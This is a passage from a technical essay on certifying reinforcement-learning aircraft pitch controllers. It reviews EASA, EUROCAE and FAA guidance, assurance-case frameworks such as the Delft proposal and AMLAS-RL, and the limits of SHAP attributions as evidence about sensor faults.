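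EASA is preparing more general rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 108 links the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to aviation law. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the resulting rulemaking task draws on Issue 2. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal also contains acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An acceptable means of compliance is one way to satisfy a rule, and applicants may propose another if they can show that it works equally well.

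NPA 2025-07 doesn't cover reinforcement learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it applies to Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

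EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers must instead train the model offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented process. Fixed weights would make the Citation controller easier to explain but would prevent it from adapting to damage in flight.

Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators the following month, EASA (2026) still called the document a proposed issue and described it as a step towards later rulemaking.

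mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the foreword and introduction, reports that the proposal still distinguishes operational from development explainability and describes the operational design domain as a proxy for traceability. Because nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, EASA aims for limited and managed uncertainty. Under one change the blog reports, a developer may be able to claim a reduction of one assurance level if its AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A network whose failure could put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive would therefore not qualify, however much it improved safety on other flights.

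EASA may not accept reinforcement learning at every assurance level, even though the technical scope includes it. For a pitch controller, the parts of Issue 3 that matter most are its criticality limit for reinforcement learning and its means of compliance for development explainability. EASA can still revise both in response to comments.

### The industry standard and the American roadmap

Authorities often accept industry standards as a way to meet their rules, as they do with DO-178C. The equivalent for machine learning will be ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. The first issue covers only supervised models that don't change in service, and airborne systems only at level C or below. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development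 that month, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue. It is preparing a separate report, with a target date of 30 June 2027, on where the current draft falls short for reinforcement learning systems. That report will not be a standard for approval, so developers of learned controllers are unlikely to have an agreed industry method before the second half of 2027.

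The first issue covers only supervised learning, so a developer might try to come within its scope by training a policy with reinforcement learning and then copying it into a tree or a second network using recorded states and commands. The copy is technically a product of supervised learning, but supervised learning needs examples with correct answers, and here the answers are commands from a policy that nobody has approved. The argument for accepting the copy is stronger when the copied controller is itself a conventional design that engineers understand, such as the model-based controller from which Bastani and colleagues obtained their stable cart-pole tree.

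The draft standard also gives explanations a smaller role than EASA does. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE describe a performance-based approach, with requirements for performance and data quality, training before deployment, and a system-level safety assessment. They treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The safeguards they list do not include explanations of individual outputs. The first issue does not cover human factors, so a developer would have to look elsewhere for guidance on what to tell pilots.

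In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in service. Developers can finish most of the assurance of a fixed system before it flies, while a system that changes needs some form of assurance for each change. The Citation controller is learning AI, the more difficult kind to assure. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it neither requires applicants to supply SHAP values nor entitles them to approval if they do.

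| Document | Status in October 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition of 2022 | Binding on applicants to whom EASA applies it | Outside the guidance it uses |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance | Deferred |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications and guidance | Deferred |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 | Proposed guidance | Included |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Excluded from first issue |
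| FAA roadmap | Plan | No approval requirements |

### Whether SHAP is necessary or sufficient

A developer who followed Issue 2 would need an explanation method, because EXP-03 calls for methods that meet the needs identified under EXP-02. That method does not have to be SHAP. For a four-input pitch controller, plots of the elevator command against each input, the gains calculated from the weights, or a readable policy could meet the same needs, often with fewer assumptions. SHAP would be necessary only if a rule required feature attributions by name, or if an applicant committed to using them in an agreed certification plan.

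SHAP is not sufficient under Issue 2 either. EASA separately asks for a safety assessment, learning assurance and an indication of confidence, none of which SHAP provides. The special condition makes the applicable objectives mandatory and doesn't let an explanation substitute for the other objectives. Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 3 nor the published summary of its introduction mentions an exception for feature attribution.

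Under DO-178C, a developer has to qualify a software tool if the tool replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. EASA proposed a similar approach to AI-based tools in its September 2026 paper. If an engineer skipped simulations of sensor faults because the SHAP plot looked normal, the authority would have good reason to ask for evidence that the SHAP software is correct. Developers using DeepSHAP would have trouble providing that evidence, because DeepSHAP's scores can be far from the exact Shapley values.

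The text that would settle the matter is an acceptable means of compliance for explanations of learned controllers. It would have to name the claim that an attribution may support, because "explains the model" is too vague to test. For the claim that an explanation predicts the effect of a sensor fault, for instance, the text could require the applicant to:

- specify the coalition function, the background data and the part of the operational design domain that the explanation covers;
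- use the explanation to predict the change in elevator command for every listed fault, then inject the faults and measure the actual changes;
- keep the largest error below a limit derived from the aircraft's control margins.

This test would give SHAP a defined role without favouring it, since any explanation method could attempt it. It would also show when an explanation is redundant, because the applicant has to inject every listed fault to check the predictions, and the results are stronger evidence about those faults than the explanation is. An authority might still value an explanation that passed, because it could help reviewers choose additional faults to test.

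## The evidence a learned pitch controller would need for certification

Authorities have not yet adopted a method for certifying controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so a developer would have to build the safety argument from research proposals and conventional practice. Engineers usually present such an argument as an assurance case, which links each safety claim to its evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw an assurance case. Its main parts are goals (the claims), strategies for splitting a goal into smaller ones, and solutions (the evidence). Engineers also record the context, the assumptions and the reasons for accepting each step, so a reviewer can challenge them separately.

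### The Delft certification proposal

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes requirements at four levels, from D for minor consequences to A for catastrophic ones. The level also depends on how much authority the learned system has. An applicant must meet the requirements of its own level and all lower levels.

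| Area | Level C | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Test cases that fairly represent operations | For deep reinforcement learning, use only in previously tested combinations of state and action |
| Training environment | A simulator with proven similarity to real operations | A safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, with every uncertainty tested |
| Aircraft | Test cases showing that the training model is fair | Training on data from the real aircraft, and safeguards if it stops responding as expected |
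| Actions | No forbidden actions in expected cases | Also no temporary "bad" states, plus safeguards and contingency plans |
| Hazards | Robustness tests over the expected range | Worst-case tests, and safeguards that predict hazards and detect untested states |
| Updates | New robustness tests | New certification after any change |

The proposal lists Shapley values and diagrams of how the action changes with the main inputs as ways to make deep reinforcement learning more explainable. But Ribeiro and colleagues hold that nobody can fully explain such a policy, so at levels A and B they limit where it may operate and do not accept a partial explanation as a substitute.

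A pitch controller cannot satisfy that limit literally, because its inputs vary continuously, so it will almost never encounter exactly the same state twice. A workable version would test a grid of states and prove how far the command can change between neighbouring points. With 100 values for each of four inputs, the grid has 100 million states, which a computer can run through a ten-neuron network in minutes. This method covers only single commands, and the proposal also calls for a separate analysis of sequences of actions.

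### AMLAS-RL

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt an existing method for supervised learning called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, and each ends with a written argument as well as the outputs listed here:

1. Scoping: the safety requirements that the learned component must meet.
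2. Safety requirements: the same requirements in a form that engineers can implement.
3. Data management: plans for training, internal testing and independent verification, in place of the fixed datasets of supervised learning.
4. Model learning: the trained policy, internal test results, and a log of design choices that includes the reward.
5. Verification: results from a separate team, whose plan the developers have not seen.
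6. Deployment: tests in the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour.

The paper identifies the difficulty of understanding learned policies as a problem, but none of the outputs it lists is an explanation. An attribution could still help in the last stage, where engineers trace a failure back to the state and action that led to it.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

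| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 per mission | At most 10% |
| 1,000 trials by the developers | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 random trials by the verifiers | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model built from 5,000 trials | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

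The trials near the obstacle show why independent verifiers should choose difficult starting points. The vehicle seemed acceptable until they tested it from such points, and the paper concludes that the team should return to stage three.

The evidence for the other starting points is weaker than it looks. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the tests report an average. A vehicle that spent 32 steps there on half its missions and none on the rest would average 16 and break the requirement half the time. The measured success rate of 60.2 per cent is also too close to the 60 per cent minimum. If the true rate were 58 per cent, about one in twelve sets of 1,000 trials would still give 60.2 per cent or better. The formal properties also swap the codes for colliding and arriving, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The results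 have the two the right way round, so this is probably a misprint, but a reviewer of a pitch controller would have to check for such mistakes.

### Six claims for a pitch controller

The following argument is hypothetical. It draws on both frameworks, but neither team proposed it, no authority has reviewed it, and its numbers are illustrative. It concerns a small transport aircraft in which a neural network commands the elevator 50 times a second. The network has ten hidden neurons and fixed weights. Its inputs are the pitch rate, the reference pitch rate, the angle of attack and the airspeed.

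| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it | Could an attribution contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward expresses the intended function | Review against the requirements; flights scored on measures outside the reward | A policy that earns a high reward but breaks a requirement | Slightly, by exposing reliance on an unsuitable input |
| The data cover the operational design domain | Ranges and combinations of conditions; tests at the edges | A permitted condition that the data omit | Slightly, by showing where responses change quickly |
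| Commands stay bounded | Proof of limits on the command and its rate of change | One permitted state or step that exceeds a limit | No |
| The loop is stable | A stability proof that includes delays; worst-case searches; flight tests | A growing oscillation from a permitted start | Only by suggesting which response to examine |
| The aircraft tolerates sensor faults | Injected faults, proof of the largest change in command, hardware tests | One listed fault that exceeds a safety limit | Yes, by suggesting which faults and states to test first |
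| No unintended behaviour remains | All the evidence above, plus independent searches for failures | Any unsafe behaviour, or one that no requirement explains | Yes, as a source of leads |

Imrie and colleagues warn that a policy can collect its reward in undesirable ways, such as always driving in reverse. A policy rewarded only for tracking, like the Citation's, could similarly wear out the elevator's actuator. SHAP explains the policy and not the reward, so it cannot show that the designers left something out of the reward.

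For the operational design domain, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, gives a method for listing operating conditions with their ranges and distributions. It notes that the description of these conditions is complete only if it omits no attribute relevant to safety. Ranges for each input are not enough, because they do not show which combinations of inputs the data cover. If engineers divide each of the four inputs into ten bands, there are 10,000 combinations, and ten hours of gentle flight could produce 1.8 million recorded states that fall into only a few of them. Ice on the wings is harder to notice than these missing combinations because it is not an input. The network can receive the same four readings whether the wing is clean or iced, and its SHAP values will then be identical.

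The command is easy to bound if the last layer is a hyperbolic tangent, as in the Citation's network, because the output then cannot exceed the chosen scale. The command's rate of change needs a separate limit. The Citation's elevator has a range of about 35 degrees, so a network that jumped from one end to the other between consecutive commands would require the elevator to move at 1,750 degrees per second.

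Stability is harder to demonstrate. To prepare the adaptive controller that flew on the Citation II, Konatala and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for the variations in the simulated aircraft that made the controller perform worst. For the pitch axis, they allowed the centre of gravity to move by 5 centimetres and the elevator's effectiveness to change by 10 per cent. They then retuned the controller for the worst aircraft found. Such a search is a better test than random sampling, but finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports 1,000 simulations from random starting conditions and correctly describes them as an empirical check, not a reachability analysis. Even if none of them failed, that would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, with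 95 per cent confidence.

No single method can establish the last claim. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review which found that formal verification, run-time monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some certification objectives. The developer could at least measure how well the search for unintended behaviour works by planting 20 known faults in copies of the controller. Finding all 20 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the search catches at least 86 per cent of faults like those planted, but it would provide little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

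### From a faulty vane to a test

The angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane that turns to face the oncoming air. Suppose the safety assessment finds that a false reading could pitch the aircraft towards a stall on approach. The engineers calculate that the aircraft remains safe if one faulty vane changes the elevator command by no more than 2 degrees. They then list the possible faults: the reading may freeze, jump to either end of its range, drift, have a constant error or arrive late.

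In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen tested their controller with the noise and constant errors of the Citation's real sensors. The simulated aircraft stayed stable, although the controller had been trained with perfect sensors. This is useful evidence about small errors, but not about a vane whose reading jumps or freezes.

Suppose that, at a fixed airspeed, the angle of attack $\alpha$ contributes a separate term to the command:

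$$u_\alpha = A\tanh\bigl(0.3\,(\alpha - 4)\bigr)$$

Positive values push the nose down. $A$ is 1.5 degrees in cruise and 4 degrees on approach. The engineers compute marginal SHAP values separately for each condition. In the background data, the angle of attack is 3 or 5 degrees equally often in cruise, and 7 or 9 degrees equally often on approach.

| | Cruise | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| True angle of attack | 5° | 9° |
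| SHAP value of the angle of attack | 0.44° | 0.38° |
| Change in command if the vane jumps to −10° | 1.94° | 7.62° |

Both SHAP values are well below the 2-degree limit, but this doesn't show that the vane is harmless. The value is lower on approach, although the fault has almost four times as much effect there. SHAP compares the current reading with readings from normal flight, and a failed vane can give a reading much further away.

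An engineer who understands this can still use the scores to decide which faults to test. In cruise, a reading 1 degree above the mean has a score of 0.44 degrees. If the response were linear, a 15-degree error would change the command by 6.6 degrees, which is over the limit. On approach, the same calculation for a 19-degree error gives 7.2 degrees. Both results justify a test. Injecting the fault shows that the change stays within the limit in cruise, because the hyperbolic tangent flattens out, but exceeds it on approach. The approach estimate is close to the test result only by coincidence, because the response first steepens and then flattens.

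The controller therefore does not satisfy this claim, and the engineers have to change the design. One option is to fit three vanes and give the network the middle reading. If healthy vanes always agree to within 0.5 degrees, a single faulty one can move the middle reading by at most 0.5 degrees. The term's steepest slope on approach is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 degrees of elevator per degree of vane reading, so the command can change by at most 0.6 degrees. A real network has no such simple formula, so a verification tool would have to prove the slope limit throughout the operational design domain.

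The proof assumes that the vanes fail independently, but ice could freeze all three. The engineers would need separate evidence for that case, such as icing tests of the vane heaters. They would also have to simulate the faults in closed loop to confirm that the 2-degree limit keeps the aircraft away from a stall. Finally, they would have to test the sensors and flight computer together. Such tests can be hard to arrange. Konatala and colleagues planned simulations with the flight hardware in the loop but could not run them, because they had no aircraft model that would connect to the flight software.

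### Minimum conditions for attribution evidence

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, published a reusable argument structure for interpretability in safety-critical systems, so a developer could make interpretability a claim of its own. Whether an attribution supports that claim or one of the six above, it should meet at least these conditions:

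- **Stated assumptions.** The developer names the coalition function and the background data, and explains why they suit the claim. Mixing cruise and approach data would have changed both scores for the vane.
- **Error bounds.** Even when the developer calculates the Shapley values exactly, the choice of background sample adds error. If commands vary with a standard deviation of 1 degree, an average over 100 randomly chosen states has a standard error of 0.1 degrees. For networks with too many inputs for an exact calculation, *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a method for computing provable bounds on the exact values.
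- **Correct predictions.** The developer uses the attribution to predict how specific changes to the inputs will change the command, and writes the predictions down before running the network. The straight-line reading of the vane's score would fail in cruise, where it predicts 6.6 degrees and the network gives 1.94.
- **Stability across retraining.** The developer trains perhaps ten networks from different random starting weights and reports how much the scores vary. If a score changes sign between networks that fly equally well, it may still be right for the one on the aircraft, but it cannot support a claim about the training method. After retraining, the developer recomputes the scores.
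- **Edge states.** The explained states include those near the stall, at the speed limits and with faulty sensors. The developer reports the worst prediction errors as well as the average.

An attribution that meets these conditions is credible evidence, but only about the changes that the developer tested.

### If the weights adapt in flight

Proofs and tests go out of date when the weights change. Under the Delft proposal, any change to a level A system leads to a new certification process, so a controller that updates its weights 50 times a second would need one after every update. The developer could instead limit how far each weight may move and prove the claims for every permitted combination. But a verifier would then have to treat the network's 50 weights as unknowns along with its four inputs, and the bounds it computed would probably be much too loose to prove the claims.

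Konatala and colleagues list 36 trials from the Citation II flights and mark seven as not meeting the design specifications. In two early failures, according to the journal account, the controller's estimated model of the aircraft had inverted parameters, and in one of them the commands were inverted too. Engineers could guard against this by rejecting any estimate in which the elevator's effect has the wrong sign, and they can read that sign without SHAP.

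Later trials changed the flaps while the controller was working. It handled a move to 15 degrees and back, but failed both times the flaps went on to 40 degrees and back. When the pilots had set the flaps to 40 degrees before switching it on, however, it had flown with slight oscillations. An assurance case for an adaptive controller therefore needs evidence about the changes between conditions as well as each condition. The team had not yet checked fault tolerance after an engine failure. They also noted in 2024 that the FAA had never certified an adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace.

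A more promising approach is to restrict what learning can change. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) presents a small library of controllers from which a learned network chooses. Switching between stable controllers can make an aircraft unstable, because one may undo the progress of another. These controllers all share one Lyapunov function, so the quadcopter stays within the safe set whatever order the network chooses, and the network can change without invalidating the proof. The guarantee holds only under the assumptions of the design model, which damage to the aircraft could violate. The paper uses simulations to examine conditions beyond those assumptions.

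### The cost of the evidence

A manufacturer could reasonably object that producing this evidence would cost more than a learned pitch controller is worth. Gain scheduling already works, and engineers know how to certify it. Proofs may be impossible to obtain for larger networks, since *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes formal verification as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons.

The hypothetical controller has only ten hidden neurons, so its size isn't the obstacle. The developer can also reduce the evidence needed by giving the network less authority. Suppose a conventional controller flies the aircraft and a simple limiter lets the network add or subtract at most 1 degree of elevator. The network's contribution can then never change by more than 2 degrees, whatever its sensor readings. That would meet the limit for a faulty vane without any analysis of the network, provided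 the conventional controller doesn't respond to the same vane. The engineers would still have to show that the aircraft remains stable if the network moves the elevator back and forth by 1 degree at the worst possible frequency.

If the safety assessment then supports a lower assurance level, the Delft proposal requires much less evidence. At level C, it requires representative tests instead of restricting the network to previously tested states. A run-time monitor can also reduce the evidence needed for the network, but the monitor and the backup controller then need evidence at the higher level. Reducing the evidence in these ways also limits what the network can do. A network limited to one degree of elevator may make the ride smoother, but it is unlikely to save a badly damaged aircraft.

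None of the six claims depends on attributions, so a developer can save money by omitting them. A developer might still compute them for a four-input network, since this takes very little effort and may suggest a useful test. Meeting the minimum conditions takes more work, and is worthwhile only if the developer wants to rely on the attributions as evidence.
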